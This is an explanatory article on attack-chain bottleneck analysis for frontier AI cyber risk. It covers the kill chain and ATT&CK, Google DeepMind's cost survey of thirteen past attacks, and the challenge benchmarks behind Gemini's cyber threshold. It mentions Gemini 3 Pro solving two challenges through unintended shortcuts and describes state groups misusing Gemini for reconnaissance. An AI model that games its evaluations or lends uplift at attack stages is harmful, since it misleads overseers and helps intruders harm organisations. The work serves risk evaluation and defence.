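# Attack-chain bottleneck analysis and AI cyber capability thresholds

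## Attack stages, bottlenecks and capability thresholds

Attack-chain bottleneck analysis is a way of judging how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone break into computer systems. An analyst divides an intrusion into stages, identifies the bottlenecks, which are the stages that hold attackers back, and tests whether the model makes those stages cheaper, faster or more reliable. The idea of dividing an attack into stages comes from ordinary network defence and predates these AI models. AI developers have adopted it because they have promised to add safeguards once their models become dangerous enough, and they need a way to tell when that happens.

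Analyzing a break-in stage by stage makes sense because it is a long process whose stages require very different skills. A model might be excellent at finding software flaws but useless at getting an employee to open an email. A single score for "hacking ability" would hide this difference, which may determine whether the model helps a real attacker at all.

### The seven stages

The best-known division of an attack into stages comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a 2011 paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the American defence company Lockheed Martin. The paper adapted the "kill chain" of United States military doctrine, which breaks an engagement into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. The military calls this a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. The version for computer intrusions, usually called the cyber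 kill chain or attack chain, has seven stages.

A hypothetical attack shows how the stages fit together. A group of thieves wants to know what a construction firm will bid for a bridge contract. They begin with reconnaissance, in which attackers research and choose a target. They read the firm's website and an old conference programme, and settle on Ruth, an estimator who handles quotes from suppliers. The next stage is weaponization, in which attackers build or adapt their tools. The thieves hide a program inside a document that looks like a supplier's price list. They then email the document to Ruth, which is the delivery stage.

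Exploitation happens when Ruth opens the document and the hidden program starts to run. Hutchins and colleagues mainly have software flaws in mind here, though they allow that intruders may take advantage of a person instead. Installation gives the program a lasting place on Ruth's computer. In the command and control stage, the program contacts a computer that the thieves run, which lets them send it instructions remotely. These stages are all preparation, and the thieves get what they want only in the last stage, actions on objectives, when they look for the bid and copy it.

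Lockheed Martin designed the model for defenders. An intruder has to get through all seven stages, so defenders can stop an attack by blocking any one of them. The paper illustrates this with three attempts by one group over seven months, each stopped by at least one defensive measure. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and, in the process, discovered a zero-day exploit (one that uses a software vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it). In March the group used the same exploit with a new delivery method, which got past the earlier defences. By June the defenders had protections at every stage from weaponization to command and control.

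An advance at one stage of an attack can be worth nothing. Hutchins and colleagues argue that even a zero-day exploit is "fruitless" if the intruders reuse tools that the defenders already recognise. But they also say that intruders reuse their tools because an intrusion would otherwise be uneconomical. An AI model that made it cheap to rebuild every tool for every attempt would therefore take away much of the advantage they attribute to defenders.

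### ATT&CK and the trouble with a fixed order

Real intruders do not always follow these stages in order. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue called ATT&CK that does not arrange attacks in a sequence. Its two main kinds of entry are tactics, which are attackers' goals, and techniques, which are the methods they use to achieve them. In the bridge case, getting into the firm's network is a tactic (ATT&CK calls it initial access), and the disguised email is a technique (phishing). MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the tactics as unordered and adds that some may never occur in a given intrusion, because an attacker's goals change during the operation.

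The catalogue is also much more detailed than the chain. MITRE first released it in 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics, and by April 2026 it had 222 techniques under 15. In *MITRE ATT&CK: Design and Philosophy*, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) place it between broad models like Lockheed Martin's, which convey an attacker's general progress but not individual actions, and databases of particular exploits, which give details of the exploits but not the circumstances of their use. Its contents come largely from public reports of intrusions, with some additions from security researchers. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that victims never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover.

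Microsoft's *What is the cyber kill chain?* lists the main criticisms usually made of the seven-stage chain: it is too linear, it focuses on malware, it copes badly with insiders who already have access, and it suits a network with a clear outer boundary. Remote work and cloud services have left many organisations without such a boundary. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, published a related criticism that the chain misses how fluidly intruders move between steps once they are inside a network.

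ATT&CK addresses the complaint about order. Paul Pols developed another alternative, the Unified Kill Chain, in 2017 by combining elements of the Lockheed Martin chain and ATT&CK into 18 stages. It covers more of what happens inside a network, and *Identification of Attack Paths Using Kill Chain and Attack Graphs* (Sadlek, Čeleda and Tovarňák, 2022) presents it as a response to the old chain's focus on malware and weak treatment of phishing. However, it is still a sequence, as the survey *MITRE ATT&CK: State of the Art and Way Forward* (2023) points out. The newer models fix some of the original's problems, but they too describe attackers people have already observed. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on modelling threats to cloud-based organisations, notes this limitation in both ATT&CK and the Lockheed Martin chain. If AI makes a new kind of attack practical, models based on past human intrusions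 may not cover it.

The linearity complaint weakens bottleneck analysis considerably in some cases, because a stage is only a bottleneck for attackers who have to go through it. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password, for example, may need no malicious document, so a model that makes such documents effortless to produce would not help him. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) prefers ATT&CK to the chain partly for this reason, calling the chain an idealised description that attackers do not always follow.

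People also use the same stage names for different things. Lockheed Martin defines exploitation as the moment when the intruder's code first runs, and puts movement between computers under actions on objectives. Microsoft puts that movement under exploitation, and adds an eighth stage, monetization, for turning the attack into income. Two analysts could therefore both call exploitation the hard part but mean different work.

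### Four things "bottleneck" can mean

The word "bottleneck" is even less precise. An analyst may mean the most expensive stage, the slowest stage, the stage most likely to fail, or the stage that needs the scarcest skill. These meanings are easy to confuse because one stage may well fit all four in a famous attack by a government agency, but in an ordinary attack each can refer to a different stage.

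Take the thieves again, and say there are eight of them. Leave out exploitation, installation, and command and control, which cost this group next to nothing. The remaining stages might look like this, with invented figures:

| Stage | Cost | Time | Chance of failure | Members who can do it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reconnaissance | $2,000 | 30 days | 5% | 8 |
| Weaponization | $40,000 | 10 days | 10% | 5 |
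| Delivery | $1,000 | 1 day | 70% | 8 |
| Actions on objectives | $3,000 | 4 days | 20% | 1 |

Weaponization is the most expensive stage, because the thieves buy their tools from somebody else. Reconnaissance is the slowest, because although anyone in the group can do it, it takes a month of reading. Delivery fails most often, since the firm's filters catch most suspicious emails and Ruth ignores some of the rest. The final stage requires the scarcest skill, because somebody has to recognise the real bid among thousands of files of drafts and costings, and only one of the eight knows the construction business well enough.

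If an AI model did all the attackers' weaponization instantly and for free, the cost of an attempt would fall from $46,000 to $6,000, but the attempt would still take 35 days and delivery would still fail 70% of the time. If the model instead only wrote better emails, cutting the delivery failure rate from 70% to 40%, each attempt would cost the same, but twice as many would get through. A model that could recognise the bid would open the crime to groups that have nobody from the construction business.

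Which of these is worst depends on what one fears. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, separates "capability uplift", which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks. Supplying a scarce skill mostly brings capability uplift, while saving time or money mostly brings throughput uplift. For a group that could not otherwise afford the tools, though, saving money would bring capability uplift too.

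The same paper broadly describes a bottleneck as a stage that presents significant hurdles for the attacker, such as time, effort, knowledge and the difficulty of working at scale. To quantify past attacks, it uses a narrower definition and counts any stage that takes at least 10% of an attack's estimated resources. This approach follows *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* (Haga, Meland and Sindre, 2020), which proposed estimating what an offender would have to invest and then raising that amount until the attack is no longer attractive. Estimating resources is sensible where records of attacks are limited. But applied to the thieves' figures, the 10% rule would identify only weaponization as a bottleneck and miss the stage where most of their attempts fail.

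### Thresholds, uplift and kinds of evidence

A capability threshold is a level of model capability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. The developer describes the level in advance, tests its models against it, and adds the promised safeguards if a model reaches it. These can include further training to make the model refuse harmful requests, filters that catch misuse, and plans for responding to misuse. A threshold is useful mostly because the developer sets it early. It is easier to say honestly what would be too dangerous before a finished product is waiting for release.

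The developer ultimately cares about uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it. Uplift depends on the attacker as much as on the model, so an expert may gain little from help that greatly expands what a beginner can do. If the thieves need ten days to prepare their document alone and two days with the model, the uplift is eight days. If a free tool already lets them do it in two days, there is no uplift, however capable the model is.

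Developers cannot test a model by giving it to criminals, so they rely on substitutes. The most common is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a security exercise in which the solver has to retrieve a hidden string of text from a test system. CTFs are easy to repeat and score, and they can isolate a single skill. But Rodriguez and colleagues note that they may involve a single target, while a real attacker faces a complex company network, and that this difference can distort estimates of what a model can do. A CTF may overstate a model's ability if the model would fail in a real network, or understate it by testing a skill that real attackers would not need.

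A cyber range is a more realistic test, in which a model can attempt a whole series of attack stages on a simulated computer network. The model has to plan, and a mistake in one stage spoils the next. A range therefore provides much better evidence about end-to-end attacks, which are carried through every stage to the goal. However, the network contains only the defences its builders included, and a model's success without human help does not measure how much it would help a human.

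Of these methods, only human uplift studies measure uplift in the sense just defined. They compare how well people do a task with and without the model. But volunteers working for an afternoon on a task that researchers chose may not resemble a motivated criminal group with a month to spare. A small average gain could also hide a large one for the few participants who most resemble real attackers.

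None of these methods yields a threshold by itself. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that defenders cannot tell what to do from a high score on a challenge, because the score is not linked to the cost of attacks. They propose measuring a model at each bottleneck by how long it takes compared with a human or existing tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task on further targets. The first three measures correspond fairly closely to the slowest stage, the stage most likely to fail, and the stage needing the scarcest skill.

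### The inference from bottleneck to threshold

Behind all this is an argument that Rodriguez and colleagues call the cost collapse argument. Advanced attacks have required a great deal of time, money and expertise, and these demands have kept them mostly in the hands of well-resourced groups. Finding a zero-day vulnerability, for instance, can take months of expert work. If AI automates the hard stages, the barrier falls. Put as a series of steps, with the policy conclusion added, the inference runs:

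1. An AI model relieves a bottleneck in the attack chain.
2. Attacks therefore become cheaper or more frequent.
3. A capability threshold, with stronger safeguards behind it, is therefore warranted.

The argument is plausible, but each inference needs support. The move from the first step to the second can fail if another stage becomes the bottleneck, as delivery did when the thieves got their tools for free. It can also fail if attackers could already buy what the model offers, or if defenders use similar models to close the gap. Adding up gains at several stages is also difficult. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as AI changes the cost of each stage, so a list of bottlenecks drawn from old attacks may become outdated just when models become good enough for it to matter.

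The move from the second step to the third requires a different kind of judgment, about how much harm cheaper attacks would cause. The result might be a thousand more nuisance emails or one more attack on a power grid, and test scores cannot show which. A developer has to decide how much additional harm would justify restricting a model that network defenders also want to use, and whether the safeguards would prevent that harm or just send the attackers to another model.

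## Google DeepMind's cost survey of thirteen past attacks

Setting a threshold this way requires knowing which stages cost attackers most. To find out, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive-security experts at Google, who attack systems to improve their defences, what thirteen real attacks would have cost. Their answers suggest that preparation, meaning researching the target and building the tools, took more than half of an average attack's resources.

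The figures are rough. Ten people with the same employer produced them, and leaving out a single attack cuts one of the averages by about 97%. Without the figures, though, the paper would only list bottlenecks and not show which ones matter most.

### Why count costs?

Rodriguez and colleagues count costs because of the cost collapse argument, which is that advanced attacks will spread if AI makes their expensive stages cheap. These stages include finding vulnerabilities, developing exploits, and deceiving people in sophisticated ways. On this view, AI could do great harm without inventing any new kind of attack. A developer who accepts the argument will worry more about whether a model can do three months of human work in a day than about whether it can do something no human can.

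This is also why they complain that ordinary test scores do not tell defenders what to do. If a company's security team learned that a model had made one stage of a common attack ten times cheaper, it would at least know which stage to examine. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, a short summary of the work, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) similarly argue that concentrating on bottlenecks helps defenders decide where to use their resources.

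The method of pricing an attack stage by stage comes from *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs*, by Haga, Meland and Sindre. They wanted a way to judge threats to new technology, which has few past attacks to learn from, and their first cases came from shipping. For each of the seven stages, an analyst lists everything the attacker needs, such as skills, equipment, software, a password or somebody to bribe. The attacker needs all of these but can often get each one in several ways, so the analyst gives each option a price range. The analyst then adds up the cheapest options to get the lowest price for the whole attack, and the most expensive ones to get the highest.

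Each price also has a confidence value, from 0 for a guess based on almost no evidence to 1 for a stable and well-documented price. The model averages these values for each resource, then multiplies the averages to get the confidence for the whole attack. Confidence therefore falls quickly as the number of resources grows. If an attack needs ten resources and each has a confidence of 0.9, the attack has a confidence of 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

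One of their examples is an attack on a ship's electronic chart system. Buying a unit to study would cost $10,000 to $30,000, although a software version is cheaper. Delivery is also expensive because the system has no outside connection, so the attacker would have to get aboard or bribe an insider. They point out that if a shipping company opened the system to online updates, it would need new protections to keep delivery expensive. A stage that is a bottleneck against one target can be trivial against another. In the bridge case, the thieves delivered their attack by emailing Ruth, and delivery was the cheapest stage.

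Eight security professionals tried the method. Seven of them had trouble telling a resource from the ways of getting it, though they improved with practice. The trial showed that people could learn to build these models, but it could not establish whether the resulting cost estimates were accurate.

The paper starts from a theory of crime with four conditions: an attractive target within reach, no capable guardian, a motivated offender, and the resources to commit the crime. Cost estimates cover only the resources, and the researchers acknowledge that their model barely addresses motive. The cost collapse argument has the same gap, because cheaper attacks lead to more attacks only if some people already want to attack and cannot afford to. That seems very likely for fraud and less certain for sabotage.

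### A basket of attacks

Google DeepMind's framework has four steps. Analysts first choose a representative set of attacks. They then look for the bottlenecks in each attack, and design tests of whether a model lowers the cost of getting past them. The paper uses 50 test challenges. Finally, analysts run the tests and combine the results into a "cost differential score", which is higher the more the model could change the cost of attacks.

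Rodriguez and colleagues compare the first step to measuring inflation. Statisticians cannot follow every price in a country, so they follow a basket of goods that represents what people buy. The paper similarly proposes a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks. By repeatedly measuring what each stage of these attacks costs, analysts can see when a new model makes a stage suddenly cheaper. They also have to update the basket as attackers change their habits, just as statisticians eventually drop video recorders and add streaming subscriptions.

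An inflation index also needs weights, because a rise in rent hurts people more than a rise in the price of nutmeg. The paper suggests that analysts might weight attacks by how common or how critical they are, but does not choose between them. If one kind of attack were a thousand times more common than another, weighting by frequency would make the score depend almost entirely on the common kind, even if the rare kind could shut down a hospital.

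To choose the attacks, the researchers drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. This team tracks hackers, and it had studied how government-backed groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini, Google's AI model. The attempts cover every stage of the attack chain. Attackers used AI to read up on published vulnerabilities, invent profiles for fake companies, and make fraudulent business emails more persuasive. Some used it to identify sensitive documents in large collections, the job that only one of the eight thieves could do.

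These records show where attackers try AI, but not what the attacks cost. Attackers may use AI simply because it is convenient, even for a job that was already cheap. The records also include failed attempts. TechTarget reported that Google's research ran during 2024 and that the groups had not found new techniques or vulnerabilities. The 12,000 attempts mostly helped the researchers decide which attacks to study, while the framework's cost figures come from the ten experts.

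The records have also aged, so a basket built now might look quite different. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported that attackers had shifted within the previous year from using AI for productivity to deploying new AI-enabled malware in real operations. By May 2026, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' "industrial-scale application" of generative models.

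### The seven archetypes

The researchers chose attacks for the basket based on how often they happen, how much harm they do, and how much AI seemed likely to help with them. They arrived at seven archetypes, or typical kinds of attack.

Phishing uses deceptive messages, as in the 2016 leak of emails from the US Democratic National Committee. Malware is harmful software, such as the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. A denial-of-service attack overwhelms a website or network so that nobody else can use it. A man-in-the-middle attack secretly intercepts communication between two parties. SQL injection reaches a website's database through the site's input fields, as in the 2015 breach of the British telecoms company TalkTalk. The sixth archetype is the zero-day attack, and the seventh is cross-site scripting, in which the attacker gets a trusted website to run harmful code in its visitors' browsers.

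Because the third criterion favors attacks that AI seems likely to help with, the basket will probably exaggerate how far AI lowers the cost of cyberattacks in general. A statistician would make the same mistake by filling an inflation basket with goods she expected to become cheaper. The bias does little harm if the purpose is early warning, since a developer wants to look first where trouble is most likely, but it would do more if somebody read the final score as a measure of the whole threat.

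The archetypes also overlap, since malware often arrives by phishing and a zero-day attack may install malware. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the non-profit SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) started with the seven archetypes as possible methods of attack. They concluded that the categories do not capture an attack's full sequence of events, because phishing, for example, is only one step. They replaced the archetypes with nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. In one, a moderately skilled group holds a small company's data to ransom. Such scenarios are much closer than the archetypes to something an analyst could price.

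For the second step, the paper's appendix lists the bottlenecks of each archetype. There are three for phishing (gathering information, creating the harmful file or link, and getting it to the target) and five each for malware and zero-day attacks. The five for malware are writing the program, keeping it hidden, delivering it, making it persist and communicating with it, which together cover nearly everything an attacker with malware has to do. Because the list does not rank the bottlenecks, a developer learns very little from it about which stage to test first.

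### How the experts made their estimates

The survey supplies the missing cost figures. It covers thirteen attacks since 2010. They include the Stuxnet malware, which sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities, and the SolarWinds espionage campaign, discovered in 2020, which reached thousands of organisations through a tampered software update.

Each of the ten experts assessed two attacks. For every stage, they estimated how many days of work a median Google expert would need without help from AI, and the attacker's other direct costs. They gave ranges instead of single figures, and their peers reviewed the estimates. The researchers then converted the working days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year and applied the 10% rule to identify the bottlenecks.

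Suppose an expert thinks a stage would take 20 days of work and $5,000 in purchases. At 250 working days a year, a $500,000 salary comes to $2,000 a day, so the stage costs $45,000. If the whole attack costs $300,000, the stage accounts for 15% of the total and counts as a bottleneck.

Assuming one standard worker lets the researchers compare an attack by a criminal gang with an attack by a spy agency. Excluding AI provides a baseline for measuring how much a model later saves. Measuring everything in money lets them add labour to purchases. They had little choice but to estimate, since attackers do not publish what they spend.

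The assumed salary affects each stage's percentage of the total cost only when some stages require purchases. If an attack involved only labour, doubling the salary would double the cost of every stage and leave the percentages unchanged. For example, an attack might have two stages, one needing 10 days of work and $20,000 in purchases, and the other needing 100 days of work and no purchases. At $2,000 a day, the first stage accounts for 17% of the total. At $200 a day, which is closer to what many attackers could earn elsewhere, it accounts for 52%. Using a Google engineer's salary for all labour therefore makes labour look more important, and purchases less important, than they are to an attacker in a poorer country.

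### What the survey found

Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took 35.94% of resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19.20%. The other five stages shared the remaining 45% or so. The average costs in money look rather different:

| Stage | Average cost | Equivalent in one expert's working days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weaponization | $206,700 | 103 |
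| Reconnaissance | $44,800 | 22 |
| Actions on objectives, with SolarWinds | $525,000 | 263 |
| Actions on objectives, without SolarWinds | $16,500 | 8 |

The last column converts each cost into expert time at the same $2,000 a day, assuming the whole cost is labour. Preparing the tools for one of these attacks would then take one expert about five months, and researching the target would take about one month.

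The two rows for actions on objectives show how much a single attack can distort the cost averages. With SolarWinds included, this stage averages $525,000, two and a half times as much as weaponization. Without it, the average is little more than a third of that for reconnaissance. To raise the average that much, the SolarWinds figure for this stage must be over $1 million, even if the average covers only one other attack. That is plausible for a long espionage campaign with many victims. But $525,000 does not describe a typical attack of any kind, and a developer who used it to decide what to test would be basing that decision largely on SolarWinds.

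The percentages have a different problem. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the averages cover only the attacks in which a stage was a bottleneck, but this cannot be right for the percentages. A bottleneck accounts for at least 10% of an attack's cost by definition, so an average over bottlenecks alone could not be below 10%, yet four of the seven percentages are. The seven also add up to about 100%, as they would if each stage's average covered every attack, because the shares within each attack add up to 100%. Leaving out the attacks in which a stage was not a bottleneck would raise that stage's average and bring the total above 100%.

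So the percentages look like averages over all thirteen attacks. If they are, they understate the share of resources a bottleneck took in the attacks where it occurred. An average of 35.94% over thirteen attacks means that weaponization's shares add up to about 467 percentage points. The four attacks in which it was not a bottleneck can account for fewer than 40 of those points, so it took between 47% and 52% of the resources on average in the other nine. The same calculation for reconnaissance gives between 27% and 36% in the seven attacks where it was a bottleneck.

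The gap between the two stages is also larger in money than in percentages. Weaponization cost 4.6 times as much as reconnaissance, but its share of resources was less than twice as large. This is probably because an average in money mostly reflects the most expensive attacks, while an average of percentages counts every attack equally. The money figures may also cover only the attacks in which each stage was a bottleneck, in which case the figures for the two stages come from different groups of attacks. The percentages are the better guide to a typical attack in the survey. A developer can learn more about the biggest attacks from the money figures, though with only thirteen cases these mostly reflect two or three attacks.

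The 10% threshold is low enough that if an attack's costs were spread evenly over the seven stages, each would take about 14% and count as a bottleneck. The rule also considers a stage's cost only as a share of its own attack's total. A $50,000 stage is a bottleneck in a $400,000 attack but not in a $1 million attack, although a group with $20,000 could not afford the stage in either case. If the worry is that AI will let poorer groups carry out attacks they could not afford before, the dollar cost matters at least as much as the percentage.

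### How far to trust the estimates

Ten experts who took two attacks each would have produced twenty estimates for the thirteen attacks, leaving at least six attacks with only one estimator. Review by colleagues would catch a careless mistake, but would be less likely to catch an assumption that everyone at Google shares, such as one about how long it takes to write a particular kind of tool with Google's resources.

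Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change a single attack scenario, then to discuss their answers and estimate again. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done, than for probabilities. Google's experts also estimated quantities, in days and dollars. They may have disagreed less, because past attacks are easier to judge than the effects of future AI, but disagreement can't be measured for any attack that had only one estimator.

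This objection weakens the money figures more than the percentages. An expert who thinks every stage takes twice as long as it does will double the estimated cost of each stage but leave its share of the total almost unchanged. The percentages are distorted only if experts misjudge some stages more than others.

The experts may have underestimated how hard the attacks were, because they were looking back at attacks that other people had already investigated and explained. Someone who reads an account of Stuxnet today starts out knowing things that its creators had to discover, and will probably underestimate how hard that was. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) argues that Stuxnet's main expense was intelligence. To damage the centrifuges, the attackers had to know in detail how Iran's engineers ran them. Engineers often pass such knowledge on to each other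 without writing it down, so getting it takes human spies, who are expensive and run serious risks.

This is hard to reconcile with the survey. If the $44,800 average for reconnaissance includes Stuxnet, then Stuxnet's reconnaissance cost at most about $580,000, even if the average covers all thirteen attacks. That is one Google expert's salary for fourteen months. If the average excludes Stuxnet, that would be because the experts put reconnaissance at less than a tenth of Stuxnet's cost, which contradicts Slayton even more directly. The experts may have counted the intelligence work under another stage, such as weaponization. In that case, two of the survey's main figures depend on where people draw the line between gathering intelligence and building the attack.

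Slayton finds that skilled labour, not technology, was the main cost of Stuxnet for both sides, so the survey's count of working days was a sensible starting point. But that labour included nuclear engineers, whom a median Google security expert could not replace.

She also warns against looking at costs alone. She argues that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme far more than what either spent on the attack or the defence. A government in that position will pay for an expensive stage, so making the stage cheaper will not change its decision. The same saving could decide whether a criminal gang attacks. The cost collapse argument is therefore strongest for attackers with modest budgets, but governments carried out at least two of the thirteen attacks in the survey.

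The most basic objection is that a stage can be cheap and still defeat most of the people who try it. Murray and colleagues built their model around this possibility, using the following formula for expected yearly harm:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from a success

To find the chance of success, Google DeepMind divides the attack into steps using ATT&CK and estimates the chance of getting through each one. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so if an attack has five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about a third of the time.

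In some of their scenarios, Murray and colleagues set the chance of success at 100% for reconnaissance and for resource development, which is ATT&CK's nearest equivalent to weaponization. They reason that an attack cannot begin until the attackers have finished preparing, so their model represents failed preparation as fewer attempts. In those scenarios, the two stages that took more than half of the resources in Google's survey therefore have no direct effect on whether an attempt succeeds. The two models are compatible because the resources needed for preparation limit how many attacks there are. An AI system that reduced those resources would mainly add attempts. It would also raise the success rate only if it improved the preparation, so that later steps went more smoothly.

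Google's survey could not have measured success rates, because it looked at attacks that worked. In the bridge case, delivery costs $1,000 and fails 70% of the time. An expert pricing a successful theft would see one email to Ruth and record a cost of $1,000. He would not see the two or three emails that, on average, had failed before it, or the tools the thieves might have had to replace each time the firm's defenders noticed one. He also would not see the groups that gave up, so a stage that stops nine groups out of ten may look easy to him.

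Studying failed attacks would help, and Lockheed Martin's account of three blocked intrusions is an early example of the data such a study would need. But an attack that fails early leaves little evidence of what the attackers spent on it.

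## Google DeepMind's stage tests and the Gemini cyber threshold

The cost survey gave Google DeepMind an idea of which stages attackers pay most for, but not whether an AI model can do the work. The company tests that with a set of hacking challenges, and it now considers the results when making decisions about releasing new versions of Gemini. During 2025, Gemini models went from solving one of the twelve hardest challenges to eleven. Google still decided that Gemini 3 Pro was below its threshold for dangerous cyber capability, mainly because the model failed every challenge in a newer set that simulates whole attacks.

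Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its current safety policy, defines capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Using challenge scores to decide whether a model has reached a CCL takes a good deal of human judgement. Google has rewritten the cyber CCL twice since 2024.

### Fifty challenges from Pattern Labs

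The challenges came from Pattern Labs, a company (now called Irregular) that tests the security risks of AI models. There are 50 of them, made up of CTFs and small test environments. They are not public, which makes it less likely that a model saw the answers during training. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues reported how an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash did on them. It solved 11:

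| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strawman (the simplest) | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 8 | 4 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | 1 |

The model's success rate varied by skill. It solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (staying hidden), 30% in malware development, 11.11% in reconnaissance and 6.25% in vulnerability exploitation.

These percentages are imprecise because they come from small counts. If each challenge tested one skill, only one set of whole numbers fits both the percentages and the total of 11 solved: 6 of 15 in operational security, 3 of 10 in malware development, 1 of 9 in reconnaissance and 1 of 16 in vulnerability exploitation. One more success in vulnerability exploitation would have put it ahead of reconnaissance.

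The model did poorly at malware development and vulnerability exploitation, solving only 4 of 26 challenges. These are the skills closest to weaponization, the stage that took the largest share of resources in the cost survey. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mostly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

They also argued that testers had concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected other areas where models show significant potential, such as reconnaissance, evasion and persistence. The challenge results support the claim of potential in evasion, since operational security was the model's best skill. The model's one success in nine is weak evidence of potential in reconnaissance. Records of real misuse are probably a better reason to worry about reconnaissance, because attackers were already using Gemini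 to research their targets.

The plan was to finish with a "cost differential score" for the model, but the paper instead presents a heat map (a chart that uses colour to show where values are high or low) and gives no overall score. Leaving out the score is understandable, because an analyst can infer very little from the share of challenges a model solves about how much money it saves. Suppose an attacker has five programming tasks that would take 1, 1, 2, 20 and 40 hours. A model that can do only the two shortest has solved 40% of the tasks but saved 2 of the 64 hours, or about 3%. To calculate a saving, an analyst would also need to know how often the model fails and how long it takes someone to notice.

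### The key skills benchmark

By November 2025, Google had made the challenges the core of its cyber testing. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a "key skills" benchmark covering four skills: reconnaissance (finding information and applying it to an attack), tool development (creating specialised software), tool usage (using existing tools for routine jobs) and operational security (staying hidden during and after the attack). Google retired its other cyber tests because they added little to what this benchmark showed.

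The company treats the benchmark as a proxy for uplift. It reasons that AI can make sophisticated attacks cheaper only by automating these skills, fully or in part, so a model's score should indicate roughly how much money the model would save an attacker.

The four skills do not correspond neatly to the seven stages of the attack chain, since an attacker needs to use tools and stay hidden in almost all of them. None of the four covers deceiving people, although Rodriguez and colleagues count sophisticated social engineering among the traditional barriers to attack. The bridge thieves needed Ruth to open their document, and skill with tools would not have made her do it. Google tests persuasion under a separate CCL for "harmful manipulation", but that CCL concerns changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, which is rather different from tricking someone into opening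 a document.

The benchmark has two versions. The first has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, which matches the Pattern Labs set. Each challenge tests one bottleneck task, such as developing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Google expected these challenges to become too easy for models, so it had the same outside company build a harder set that simulates end-to-end attacks. For example, a model might have to research a target, exploit a vulnerability, map the network behind it and then exploit a second vulnerability. The new set also covers all seven archetypes from the original framework.

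In both versions the model works as an agent that can run commands, write scripts and search the web. A supporting program prompts it to make and revise plans. Google runs the model on each challenge between 10 and 200 times, depending on the model and the difficulty, and gives it credit if at least one attempt succeeds.

This scoring rule makes a large difference. If a model has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting credit after n attempts is:

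1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of getting credit after 10 attempts and about an 87% chance after 200. The same model could therefore look incapable or capable depending on how many attempts the testers made, and unequal numbers of attempts could explain part of any difference between two models.

A lenient rule makes sense for an early warning. Google notes in its framework that other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into testing them. A criminal group with a good reason to break into a company might run a model two hundred times.

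But whether an attacker can tolerate 199 failures depends on the stage. The thieves could have a model rebuild their disguised document two hundred times on their own computers without anyone noticing, while sending Ruth two hundred emails would attract attention. The rule is therefore a reasonable measure of help with weaponization, where failures are private and have little consequence, but it will overstate a model's usefulness at stages where a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

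### Eleven of twelve, and none of thirteen

Google concentrated on the 12 hard challenges. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of them, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, two of them through unintended shortcuts. Google's experts reviewed those two attempts and concluded that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way. To be cautious, Google counted both as solved. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro would have solved 9 of 12, still 50% more than the Gemini 2.5 models.

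The score took Gemini 3 Pro over the alert threshold, a level set below a CCL to warn that a model may reach the CCL before Google's next full assessment. The first version of the benchmark had also nearly stopped being useful. Only one hard challenge was left to solve, so a model slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro and a vastly better one would both score 12 of 12.

On the new set, by contrast, Gemini 3 Pro could not complete any of the 13 challenges from start to finish. Google called these results preliminary but took them as confirmation that the model was still below the CCL.

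How much the 13 failures establish depends partly on how many times the model attempted each challenge. If a model fails all 200 of its attempts at a challenge, we can be 95% confident that its chance of success per attempt is below 1.5%. If it fails all 10 of its attempts, the chance could still be as high as 26% at the same confidence level, and a tool that broke into a network one time in four would be useful to an attacker.

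A more serious problem is that the CCL concerns uplift, while an end-to-end test measures what the model can do alone. A model might be able to do everything in the bridge theft except write an email that Ruth would believe. It would fail the test every time and score the same as a model that could do nothing. But one of the thieves could write the email himself, and the model would still have saved the group most of its money.

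Gemini 3 Pro's failure on all 13 challenges is decent evidence that it would not have turned amateurs into capable intruders. If the model gets stuck halfway through an attack, a beginner will not know how to fix the problem, and the need for expertise still protects the target. An expert could often fix it and carry on, so the failure is much weaker evidence that the model would not have saved capable intruders a lot of time.

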